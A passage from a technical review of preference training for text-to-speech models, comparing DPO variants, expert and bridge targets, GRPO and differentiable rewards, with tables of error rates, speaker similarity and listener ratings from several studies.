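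The choice of score mattered less than the choice of pairs. When an ordinary recogniser ranked the clips by their words alone, the combined error rate was 2.95%. Increasing the weight of the tags from 1 to 10 lowered the error rate for non-verbal sounds from 21.3% to 18.1% but raised the rate for words from 2.1% to 2.5%. A developer can trade one kind of accuracy for the other without changing the loss.

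Eleven volunteers compared a model trained on ranked outputs with one that had received further SFT. For this test, the outputs were ranked by a combination of error rate and UTMOS, and each sentence contained at least two non-verbal sounds.

| Question | DPO model better | No preference | SFT model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of non-verbal sounds | 17.4% | 68.6% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy of words | 9.5% | 83.4% | 7.1% |
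| Overall naturalness | 34.5% | 30.6% | 34.9% |

The differences in accuracy are statistically significant if all judgements are independent, but five people judged each clip, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Listeners favoured the DPO and SFT models almost equally for naturalness, although an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored the DPO model 2.97 out of 5 and the SFT model 2.37.

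### What encoding does to a recording

Vu and colleagues trained "student" models to learn from an expert's speech. The students were CosyVoice, with 300 million parameters, and GPT-SoVITS. The expert speech was either human recordings from the LibriTTS audiobook collection or clips from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger synthesiser with 1.7 billion parameters. The expert's clip was always the preferred sample and the student's own clip the rejected one. The study can compare experts and losses, but it did not include pairs of ranked student outputs, so it can't show whether learning from an expert works better than ranking the student's own outputs.

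A student can learn from an expert's clip only after an encoder converts it into the student's own speech tokens, so any detail the tokens leave out is lost. To measure this loss, the researchers encoded expert clips into CosyVoice's tokens and immediately decoded them.

| Speech | Speaker similarity | Predicted quality (NISQA) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice before training | 0.709 | 4.36 |
| Recordings | 0.672 | 4.07 |
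| Recordings after encoding | 0.721 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.753 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-TTS after encoding | 0.798 | 4.37 |

The recordings originally had fewer word errors than CosyVoice's speech, but encoding removed most of this advantage. Clips from Qwen3-TTS kept their advantage, as their word error rate (WER) rose only from 2.7% to 2.9% after encoding, compared with 4.2% for CosyVoice. SpeechAlign's system had similarly lost accuracy when it rebuilt speech from the tokens of real recordings.

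Encoding raised the recordings' predicted quality, perhaps because the tokens omit background noise and the decoder produces clean sound. Even so, the encoded recordings were hardly better than the student's speech on any of the three measures. In every pair used for DPO, the recording was still labelled as better. If two clips are about equally good, training on such labels mostly teaches the student other differences between recordings and its own speech.

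### Four losses and two values of β

Vu and colleagues used four losses to train CosyVoice on recordings. DPO and WPO compare the implicit rewards of the two samples in a pair, while APO-zero and NCA have a separate term for each sample. They trained with each loss once at β = 0.1 and once at β = 0.01, making two passes through about 36,000 pairs in each run.

The table gives WER on LibriTTS and on SEED, a second set of English test sentences. The last two columns show the change in average log-probability per token for the recordings and for clips the student generated before training. A change of −0.35 makes a typical token about 30% less probable.

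| Loss and β | WER, LibriTTS | WER, SEED | Change for recordings | Change for student's old clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.87% | 4.27% | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.35 | −1.45 |
| DPO, 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.47 | −22.30 |
| WPO, 0.1 | 4.81% | 6.58% | −0.30 | −1.19 |
| WPO, 0.01 | 25.57% | 49.08% | −3.47 | −8.45 |
| APO-zero, 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.08 | −0.52 |
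| APO-zero, 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.06 | −9.24 |
| NCA, 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| NCA, 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.06 | −7.08 |

DPO made the recordings less probable, even though they were the preferred samples. None of the recordings in the test became more probable under DPO or WPO at either value of β, whereas at least 96% did under APO-zero and NCA.

The changes under DPO show that the policy easily separated the two kinds of speech. In a clip of 250 tokens, the log ratios for β = 0.1 would differ by about 275. This gives a margin of 27, far above the level at which a pair's weight in the gradient approaches zero. For β = 0.01, the margin would be 47.

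A fall in the probability of the student's old clips does not predict bad speech. With β = 0.01, APO-zero reduced that probability more than WPO did, yet its WER was 3.77%, compared with 25.57% for WPO. The probability removed from the old clips must have gone to other speech, which was still accurate under APO-zero. The separate term for the recordings may explain this, but the experiment does not prove it.

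APO-zero and NCA avoided the damage but did not improve the student much. They lowered the starting model's WER by at most 0.2 percentage points on LibriTTS and 0.9 points on SEED. Vu and colleagues treat small differences with caution because most of their results are single estimates.

### Why β = 0.01 worked for one kind of pair

The collapse of DPO at β = 0.01 seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that 0.01 was the best of three values. But their best result came from pairs in which the model had generated both clips. Such clips differ in many small ways that vary from pair to pair, so a change that widens the margin on one pair may narrow it on another. Recordings probably differ from generated speech in the same way in nearly every pair. The updates then all move the policy in the same direction, and a lower β lets it move further before the weight on the pairs fades. Koel-TTS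 used a β of 0.01 for both kinds of pair, and its results fit this explanation.

The length of training may also matter. Tian and colleagues evaluated their models after about 300 updates with large batches and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Vu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and only two pairs per batch, so two passes through the data took about 36,000 updates, which gave their models far more opportunity to drift.

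A high β doesn't always prevent collapse either. The non-verbal model collapsed with recordings at β = 0.75, while CosyVoice lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on LibriTTS at β = 0.1. β multiplies a sum over all the tokens in a clip, and the number of tokens per second differs between systems, so the same value can allow very different changes to each model. A value from one speech model is therefore only a starting point for another.

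### Expert speech from a stronger synthesiser

Synthetic expert speech gave better results. DPO with Qwen3-TTS clips as preferred samples and β = 0.1 lowered CosyVoice's WER from 3.87% to 3.27% on LibriTTS and from 4.27% to 2.60% on SEED. WPO, APO-zero and NCA also lowered WER on both tests. Predicted quality rose slightly under all four losses, but speaker similarity on LibriTTS fell from 0.731 to 0.712 with DPO.

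The synthetic clips from Qwen3-TTS were more accurate than the recordings after encoding, and they were also more probable under the student model, CosyVoice. Before training, CosyVoice gave their tokens an average log-probability of −2.26, compared with −2.53 for its own clips and −2.73 for the recordings. The Qwen3-TTS clips therefore fit the original advice for DPO, to use outputs that the reference policy could plausibly produce, much better than the recordings did.

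An extra weighting of the pairs complicates the comparison between the two experts. In the main experiments, Vu and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by

w = 4s(1 − s),

where s is the typical token probability in the expert's clip divided by that in the student's clip, with a maximum of 1. The weight is highest when s = 0.5 and zero when the expert's clip is at least as probable per token as the student's. This was true of the Qwen3-TTS clips on average, so many of those pairs may have had no effect on training. Some of the difference between the experts could come from this selection. A separate test with equal weights gave similar or slightly better results, so the formula itself was not a clear improvement.

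The second student, GPT-SoVITS, did worse with recordings than the first, as DPO nearly doubled its WER on LibriTTS from 9.5% to 18.1%. Training on synthetic clips instead lowered that WER from 9.5% to 7.5% but raised WER on SEED from 4.3% to 4.5%. Its speaker similarity on LibriTTS improved from 0.39 to 0.48.

### Expert probability and the quality of generated speech

The next table shows four runs with β = 0.1. In these runs, checking whether the expert's clips became more probable would have been a poor way to judge training. WER is measured on LibriTTS.

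| Student, expert and loss | Change in log-probability per token of expert speech | WER before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS, APO-zero | +0.15 | 3.87%, 3.32% |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS, DPO | −0.32 | 3.87%, 3.27% |
| CosyVoice, recordings, DPO | −0.35 | 3.87%, 4.59% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, APO-zero | +0.14 | 9.50%, 11.78% |

Each kind of change occurred with both better and worse speech. The expert's clips lost almost the same amount of probability in the two DPO runs, yet one student improved and the other got worse.

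As with text, DPO can make a preferred sample less likely while making similar outputs more likely, so it may still have moved the student towards speech with the expert's strengths. With Qwen3-TTS, those strengths included greater accuracy, which the recordings had mostly lost in encoding. This would explain the results of the two DPO runs, but Vu and colleagues did not test it directly.

The result also depends on the test sentences. The GPT-SoVITS run that made more errors on LibriTTS made fewer on SEED, where its WER fell from 4.27% to 3.83%.

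### Bridge targets

A bridge target begins with an expert's output and ends with the student's. The idea comes from work on text. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a stronger language model write the first few tokens of an answer and the model being trained write the rest. They found that a reward model's score for an answer's first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with its score for the whole answer, so a good opening should lead to a better answer.

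The method balances the quality of the training answers against their familiarity to the model being trained. In the experiments, a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own, while Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that had already received extensive instruction training learned more from their own pairs. An expert opening raised the quality of the answers while leaving most of the text to the model being trained. Openings of only 2 to 8 tokens were enough to raise the reward.

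For speech, Vu and colleagues kept between 40% and 80% of the expert's tokens and had the student continue from there with the same text and voice. Training then had two phases of one pass each:

- In the first phase, the bridge clip was the preferred sample and the student's original clip the dispreferred one.
- In the second phase, the complete expert clip was the preferred sample and the dispreferred one was a new clip from the partly trained student.

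For the text version, Wang and colleagues generated five answers with expert openings and used a reward model to choose both the preferred and the dispreferred one, so both answers in a pair began with expert tokens. The speech version is less of a compromise because only the preferred clip contained expert tokens. The policy could still separate the pair by recognising them.

The table shows WER on LibriTTS for training on complete expert clips (first figure in each cell) and for the bridge method (second figure). The starting WER was 3.87% for CosyVoice and 9.50% for GPT-SoVITS.

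| Loss | CosyVoice, recordings | CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | GPT-SoVITS, recordings | GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59%, 4.26% | 3.27%, 4.27% | 18.12%, 9.50% | 7.54%, 7.01% |
| WPO | 4.81%, 4.18% | 3.22%, 4.29% | 13.03%, 9.49% | 7.59%, 7.46% |
| APO-zero | 3.73%, 3.80% | 3.32%, 3.38% | 11.78%, 9.50% | 6.73%, 6.76% |
| NCA | 3.76%, 3.78% | 3.62%, 3.48% | 9.71%, 9.50% | 7.20%, 7.08% |

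With recordings, the bridge method reduced the increase in errors from DPO and WPO, but CosyVoice still made more errors than before training. With synthetic speech, it eliminated CosyVoice's gains under those two losses. The method helped GPT-SoVITS slightly under three of the four losses, though its effect on the SEED sentences was mixed.

The LibriTTS figures for GPT-SoVITS's recovery with recordings may contain an evaluation error. Under all four losses, the bridge models had the same speaker similarity and predicted quality as the untrained model, to three decimal places, and almost the same WER. Four separately trained models are unlikely to match the original so closely, and on SEED their results differed from the untrained model's and from one another.

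The researchers also measured WER after each phase for CosyVoice with synthetic speech. The untrained student had a WER of 3.91% on this set of 1,000 sentences.

| Loss | Bridge, after phase 1 | Bridge, after phase 2 | Complete expert clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.19% | 4.23% | 3.30% |
| WPO | 3.31% | 4.33% | 3.25% |
| APO-zero | 3.39% | 3.38% | 3.31% |
| NCA | 3.48% | 3.49% | 3.65% |

The bridge clips worked well, but under DPO and WPO the second phase undid the improvement. DPO's WER rose by 1.04 percentage points between the phases (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50), so the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the rise.

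One possible reason is that the dispreferred clips in the second phase came from an improved student. Training made these clips less probable and barely raised the probability of the expert's clips on average, so it may have discouraged what the student had just learned. SpeechAlign also used new dispreferred samples in each round and improved for three rounds, so refreshing them is not always harmful. The second phase here also changed the preferred samples and restarted the optimiser, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

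Distance from the starting model doesn't explain the decline. The researchers ran each model on the same expert clips and measured how far its next-token probabilities had moved from the original student's. The average KL divergence per token was 0.39 for DPO on complete clips and 0.27 after the second bridge phase, but the model that had moved further made fewer errors.

### Teaching expressive delivery

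A synthetic expert can also supply a quality the student lacks. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to adapt its delivery to the text even when the voice sample was flat. They used Qwen3-TTS, which was the expert in the previous study, as the student and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS as the expert.

For each text, the expert model, Gemini, produced one clip and the student model produced ten. A speech recogniser removed inaccurate clips, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a pair only if it judged the expert's delivery more suitable for the text. To add variety, the researchers used voice conversion, which changes the speaker while aiming to keep the words and intonation. After further checks on quality, accuracy and speaker similarity, they had 20,000 pairs in 500 voices.

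The table compares DPO on these pairs with SFT and DPO on an earlier set of 150,000 clips in 30 voices. The emotion score is from an automatic benchmark, averaged over ten voices. WER and speaker similarity are for English. Listeners rated the last three qualities from 1 to 5.

| Training | Emotion score | WER | Speaker similarity | Naturalness | Expressiveness | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
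| None | 18.5 | 1.23% | 0.72 | 4.15 | 3.40 | 4.00 |
| SFT, 30 voices | 59.5 | 1.66% | 0.60 | 4.05 | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| DPO, 30 voices | 30.6 | 2.17% | 0.66 | 3.95 | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| DPO, 500 voices | 66.8 | 1.65% | 0.55 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |

The student became more expressive, but its English speech was less accurate and less like the target voice. The changes were smaller in listeners' ratings than on the benchmark. After DPO with 500 voices, listeners' ratings rose by 0.3 for expressiveness and fell by 0.3 for naturalness. For naturalness, the 95% confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap, but the gap between them is small.

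On the 30-voice data, imitating the expert through SFT improved emotion more than DPO did. However, in a test with one familiar voice, which is not in the table, SFT lowered the score for difficult pronunciations from 65.3 to 53.3, while DPO raised it to 69.1.

The improvement with 500 voices may be partly due to the stricter checks as well as the variety of voices, because the two datasets differed in size and construction. A fairer comparison kept the number of converted pairs at 20,000 and increased the number of voices from 100 to 500. Five of the six benchmark scores rose, including emotion from 86.9 to 89.8 for one familiar voice.

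Hu and colleagues did not train a model on its own best and worst clips, so their results don't show that the expert was necessary. They used DPO as the first of three stages, and in the later two they trained the student on its own outputs.

### Choosing preferred samples in practice

Based on the non-verbal experiment, ranked outputs are the safest default for DPO, provided that developers save the model often and stop training when errors start to rise. However, every preferred sample must come from something the model can already do, so if none of the eight clips contains crying, ranking them can't teach the model to produce it. Neither the SFT model nor the DPO model in that study ever produced recognisable crying, which Li and colleagues attribute to having only 1,288 examples in the training data.

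Recordings can supply missing examples, but these results favour using them in SFT first. For developers who still want to use them as preferred samples, the results support APO-zero or NCA over DPO or WPO, though APO-zero's higher error rate with GPT-SoVITS on LibriTTS shows that this choice does not guarantee improvement. The hybrid rule offers little protection, because a recording with no reading errors can still be a poor training target.

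A stronger synthesiser is worth trying when the student lacks accuracy or expressiveness. Before training, a developer can encode and decode a sample of the expert's clips and check whether they are still better than the student's. It is just as important to check after training that the model still sounds like the target voice, since the most expressive DPO model also lost the most speaker similarity. For bridge targets, the results support testing the model after the first phase and keeping that version if the second phase makes it worse.

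These recommendations are based on four student models, two of them versions of CosyVoice, and on English and Mandarin speech. Vu and colleagues gave confidence intervals for some comparisons, but these reflect only the choice of test speakers and sentences, so another training run could produce a different result. Their study had no listening test, and the volunteers in the non-verbal study did not hear any model trained with recordings as preferred samples. The evidence that such pairs do harm therefore comes entirely from automatic measures. There is little doubt about the harm when the error rate is 93%, but more when the difference is a few tenths of a point.

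## Offline pairs or online reinforcement learning in current speech systems

A developer who ranks a model's own clips must also decide when to generate them. DPO normally uses a fixed set of clips generated before training, while online reinforcement learning, usually GRPO or a similar algorithm, generates new clips throughout training. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe speech systems that use one method or the other, and some that use both.

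### Four versions of one sentence

Suppose a model speaks the same ten-word sentence four times. The table shows a score for each clip, based on two formulas from *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes two speech models from Inworld. The accuracy reward is exp(−2.5 × WER), where WER is the word error rate, and the similarity reward is (speaker similarity + 1) / 2. The score in this example is the average of the two rewards.

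| Clip | Wrong words | Speaker similarity | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| D | 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.22 |

In GRPO, the current policy generates the clips during training. Their average score is 0.80, and each clip's advantage is its score minus that average. Training then adjusts the policy to increase

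¼ × [0.13 log π(A) + 0.08 log π(B) + 0.01 log π(C) − 0.22 log π(D)].

A and B become more probable, D becomes less probable and C hardly changes. All tokens in a clip share its advantage, so the six correct words in D lose probability along with the four wrong ones. Training then discards the clips, and the updated policy generates four new ones when the sentence comes up again.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) used this simple form in *Align2Speak*. Other versions also clip the change in each token's probability, as PPO does, or subtract a KL penalty.

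For DPO, the starting model generates the four clips before training, and software scores them once. The usual recipe keeps A as the preferred sample and D as the dispreferred one, and discards B and C. Training computes the probabilities of A and D under the policy and the reference policy, and can reuse the pair in every pass through the data. The loss uses only the order of the two scores, so it would be the same if A had beaten D by 0.01 instead of 0.34.

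GRPO gives little weight to a group of clips with nearly equal scores, unless the developer divides the advantages by their standard deviation. With that division, clip A has an advantage of 0.96, but the best clip in a group scoring 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 would have an advantage of 1.73, although it is hardly better than the rest. Inworld left out the division for this kind of reason.

### Systems trained on fixed pairs

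In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that repeats a recorded sentence in another person's voice and speaking style. For supervised training, they used synthetic speech as the input and real recordings as the target. They argued that a model that learns to imitate synthetic speech can be no better than the synthesiser.

In use, however, the input is a real recording too. On their own test set, the model had a WER of 4.3% with synthetic input and 15.8% with real input. They used DPO to reduce this gap, and this time both samples in each pair were the model's own outputs. In each of two rounds, the model generated eight clips for each of 150,000 real inputs:

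- The first round concentrated on intelligibility. The preferred clip needed a WER at least 5 percentage points lower than the other clip's, and slightly higher scores on two measures of similarity to the target voice.
- The second round used new clips from the improved model and concentrated on voice likeness. It dropped the minimum difference in WER and doubled the minimum differences in similarity.

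On a public test set, the two rounds together lowered WER from 12.8% to 8.3% and raised speaker similarity from 0.571 to 0.601. On Feng and colleagues' own test set, WER fell to 13.8% with real input and 3.6% with synthetic input, so the gap between the two shrank only from 11.5 to 10.2 points. DPO mostly made the model more accurate on both kinds of input, although they describe it as bridging the gap.

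The Chinese retailer JD used DPO for *JoyVoice*, calling it Acoustic Preference Optimization (APO). It applies the ordinary DPO loss to speech tokens and is unrelated to the anchored preference optimisation behind APO-zero. Under JD's pairing rule, A and B in the example would each pair with both C and D, so all four clips would contribute.

This training lowered the character error rate on Chinese test sentences from 1.13% to 0.73%, a 35% reduction, although the text of *JoyVoice* gives 48.4%. Human recordings score 1.26% on the same test, so further gains on it may reflect the recogniser's behaviour more than the quality of the speech.

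Mistral's Voxtral TTS generates one token per time step with a language model and the other 36 with flow matching. Its developers summed two DPO losses, one for each part. According to the paper *Voxtral TTS*, WER fell in eight of nine languages, with the largest drop in German, from 4.1% to 0.8%, but rose in Hindi from 3.4% to 5.0%. Speaker similarity changed by no more than 0.01, although it was one of the measures used to form the preference pairs.

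DPO is also still used for narrower goals. *EmpDPO* (2026) describes training a model to stress marked words, with only 5,171 pairs in six languages.

### Systems trained with online rewards

Inworld used GRPO with eight clips per text. When the developers rewarded just one of WER, speaker similarity or DNSMOS, that measure improved. Rewarding an equal combination of the three improved them all. On English sentences of various lengths, average WER fell from 7.9% after SFT to 6.3% in the finished 1.6-billion-parameter model, and from 6.9% to 5.1% in the 8.8-billion-parameter one.

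A lower word error rate (WER) does not necessarily make speech sound better. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO in two stages to Audio8-TTS, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The first stage rewarded low WER and high speaker similarity. The second kept these rewards and added the score from a "realism critic", a network that compares each generated clip with a human recording of the same sentence.

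To train the critic, the researchers had listeners rank six existing synthesisers that read the same sentences in the same voices. Human recordings ranked first. Four of the synthesisers supplied training clips, and the critic also ranked the other two correctly.

Such a critic could learn to recognise each synthesiser by its artefacts, much as a policy trained with DPO can learn to tell recordings from generated speech. To discourage this, Cai and colleagues made versions of each clip with shorter and shorter pauses. The critic learned to give lower scores as the pauses shrank. For the versions with no pauses, training pushed the synthesisers' scores together, on the assumption that any remaining difference came from artefacts. The method isolates pauses but gives no comparable control over pitch or loudness.

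| Measure | After SFT | After first GRPO stage | After realism stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, nine main languages | 5.41% | 5.01% | 4.86% |
| Speaker similarity, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Error rate, 13 other languages | 22.36% | 22.53% | 20.77% |
| Speaker similarity, 13 other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

In a blind test, listeners rated the SFT model and the first GRPO model about equally and the final model substantially higher, though Cai and colleagues give no figures. The near-equal ratings suggest that the first stage's gains in accuracy and similarity were too small for listeners to value.

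Audio8-TTS also uses ground-truth recordings to help score the clips. The policy never trains directly on the recordings' tokens at this stage, which avoids the problems they cause as preferred samples. However, the critic needs a real recording of every training sentence.

The company Fish Audio has moved further from standard measures. It trained its S2 model with combined rewards for accuracy, predicted quality and speaker similarity. According to *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), each of these either penalises expressive speech or cannot detect it. For Drama 3, the company therefore uses a single reward model of human preference. The training follows the RLHF pipeline that DPO was designed to replace, but with GRPO instead of PPO and without the KL penalty.

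### Both methods in one system

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS with DPO on pairs based on human feedback, then with reinforcement learning, using GSPO and rule-based rewards. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that compares probabilities for whole sequences instead of single tokens. Hu and colleagues used the same order when they made the model more expressive. This order is practical because people can judge a fixed set of clips once, while software can score new clips throughout training.

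Developers can also use different methods for different parts of a model. *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes DPO-style losses for the language model in CosyVoice 2 and GRPO for the flow-matching network that turns the language model's tokens into sound.

Developers can use either DPO or GRPO with Magpie-TTS, an NVIDIA speech model. The DPO instructions are to use six clips per text, set β to 0.01, and discard any pair whose better clip has a character error rate above 1%. GRPO defaults to 12 clips per text and no KL penalty.

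NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization* generally recommends GRPO because it adapts to what the model can currently do, needs no stored clips and can combine several rewards. The last reason is weak because developers often combine several measures to rank clips for DPO too. The guide recommends DPO when human judgements are available or when developers want close control over the pairs.

### Direct comparisons of DPO and GRPO

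Few researchers have compared the two methods on the same speech model. Hussain and colleagues ran the most direct test, applying GRPO to the Koel-TTS model they had earlier trained with DPO. They used the same texts and voice samples, and rewarded accuracy and speaker similarity.

The table gives results with and without classifier-free guidance. This technique makes one prediction with the text and voice sample and another without them, then exaggerates the difference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five generation runs.

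| Training | Guidance | Character error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.68% ± 1.13 | 0.637 ± 0.008 |
| DPO | No | 0.89% ± 0.15 | 0.667 ± 0.003 |
| GRPO | No | 0.56% ± 0.24 | 0.759 ± 0.002 |
| None | Yes | 0.57% ± 0.11 | 0.720 ± 0.004 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.55% ± 0.10 | 0.729 ± 0.003 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.53% ± 0.16 | 0.783 ± 0.005 |

GRPO had a clear advantage in speaker similarity. Its advantage in accuracy was uncertain without guidance and disappeared when guidance was used. Predicted naturalness was practically the same for both methods, and there was no listening test.

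The experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh clips. GRPO used up to about 1.5 million clips (2,000 steps, with 64 texts per step and 12 clips per text), while the DPO pairs came from about 350,000. Half of GRPO's clips also used guidance, which may have helped the model when guidance was off. Whisper both supplied GRPO's accuracy reward and measured the final error rate, so some of the gain could be specific to that recogniser.

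The Korean call-centre study also used both methods, but it used automatic scores for GRPO and human labels for DPO, so it cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the feedback.

### Differentiable rewards

In GRPO, the scorer returns one number for a whole clip, which doesn't show which tokens to change. With a differentiable reward, training can follow the gradient from the score back to each token. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) introduces such a method, DiffRO, which Alibaba used for CosyVoice 3.

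To get a gradient past the discrete choice of tokens, DiffRO uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the scores of the possible tokens and picks the highest. To calculate gradients, it treats this pick as a smooth function of the token probabilities. A frozen speech recogniser then reads the tokens directly, without converting them to sound, and the reward is

R = log P(intended text | speech tokens).

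DiffRO's gradient raises the probability of token changes that would make the intended text easier to recognise. The method needs no preference pairs or groups of clips. It can also use networks that predict emotion or listening quality as rewards, as long as they accept speech tokens.

*CosyVoice 3* (2025) says its developers wanted an alternative because turning tokens into sound requires two further networks, and the resulting clips are often so similar that good and bad ones are hard to tell apart. The previous version used DPO, but its paper, *CosyVoice 2* (2024), already mentions a differentiable reward as a simpler option, because DPO runs two models on two samples at every step.

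The JoyVoice paper reports results for CosyVoice 3 and JoyVoice, which allows a rough comparison. Both language models have about half a billion parameters. Each cell gives the values before and after preference training or reward optimisation.

| Measure | CosyVoice 3 with DiffRO | JoyVoice with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Character error rate, Chinese | 1.16%, 0.75% | 1.13%, 0.73% |
| WER, English | 2.02%, 1.76% | 1.75%, 1.45% |
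| Character error rate, difficult Chinese | 6.08%, 5.09% | 6.07%, 5.56% |
| Speaker similarity, Chinese | 0.780, 0.774 | 0.780, 0.786 |
| Speaker similarity, English | 0.718, 0.695 | 0.710, 0.718 |

DiffRO and DPO improved accuracy by similar amounts, except on difficult sentences, where DiffRO did better. Speaker similarity fell slightly with DiffRO and rose slightly with DPO. The models also differ in training data and design, so the table cannot show which method is better.

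In *DMOSpeech 2*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined differentiable rewards with GRPO. Their speech generator needs only four denoising steps, so gradients can pass through all of them. But it also needs the length of the clip in advance, which a separate network chooses from 300 possible values. They trained that network with GRPO by trying several lengths for each sentence and scoring the results.

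Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning can do essentially no better than generating many clips and keeping the best. This limit does not always hold for preference training, because ARDM-DPO produced more pitch variation with one clip than its starting model did with the best of 64.

### Computing cost, outdated pairs and exploited scorers

Online training requires a lot of computation. With Hussain and colleagues' settings, each step requires 768 new clips, and each must go through a decoder, a recogniser and a speaker network. For this reason, NVIDIA's example settings process only two texts at a time, which still produces 24 clips. Fish Audio avoids some of this computation by using a reward model that takes speech tokens directly as input.

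Training on fixed pairs takes less compute than online reinforcement learning, and developers can inspect and filter the pairs beforehand. However, the experiments on text showed that fixed pairs go out of date as the policy changes. MimicLM's second round is a compromise, since it refreshes the pairs once.

Online training also gives the policy repeated chances to exploit the scorer, so developers add safeguards against the weaknesses they foresee. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a system that sets the whole reward to zero when a clip has too many errors. Otherwise, the model could get a high score for expressive speech that makes no sense.

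Cai and colleagues expected their critic to score long clips higher because it had learned to reward pauses, so they penalised clips more than 35% longer than the human recording. Clip length stayed within 6% of its starting value, but this kind of safeguard works only against weaknesses that developers anticipate.

Developers still depend on human comparisons for qualities that no automatic measure captures, such as whether a line of dialogue sounds convincing. They can train on the comparisons directly with DPO, as Alibaba did, or train a reward model on them first, as Fish Audio did. DPO is simpler when there are only a few hundred comparisons, because a reward model needs enough examples to score clips outside its training data. With a reliable reward model, however, the same comparisons can guide training on any number of new clips. Neither the NVIDIA nor the Korean experiment tested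 this choice, which would require training with both methods on the same human comparisons.
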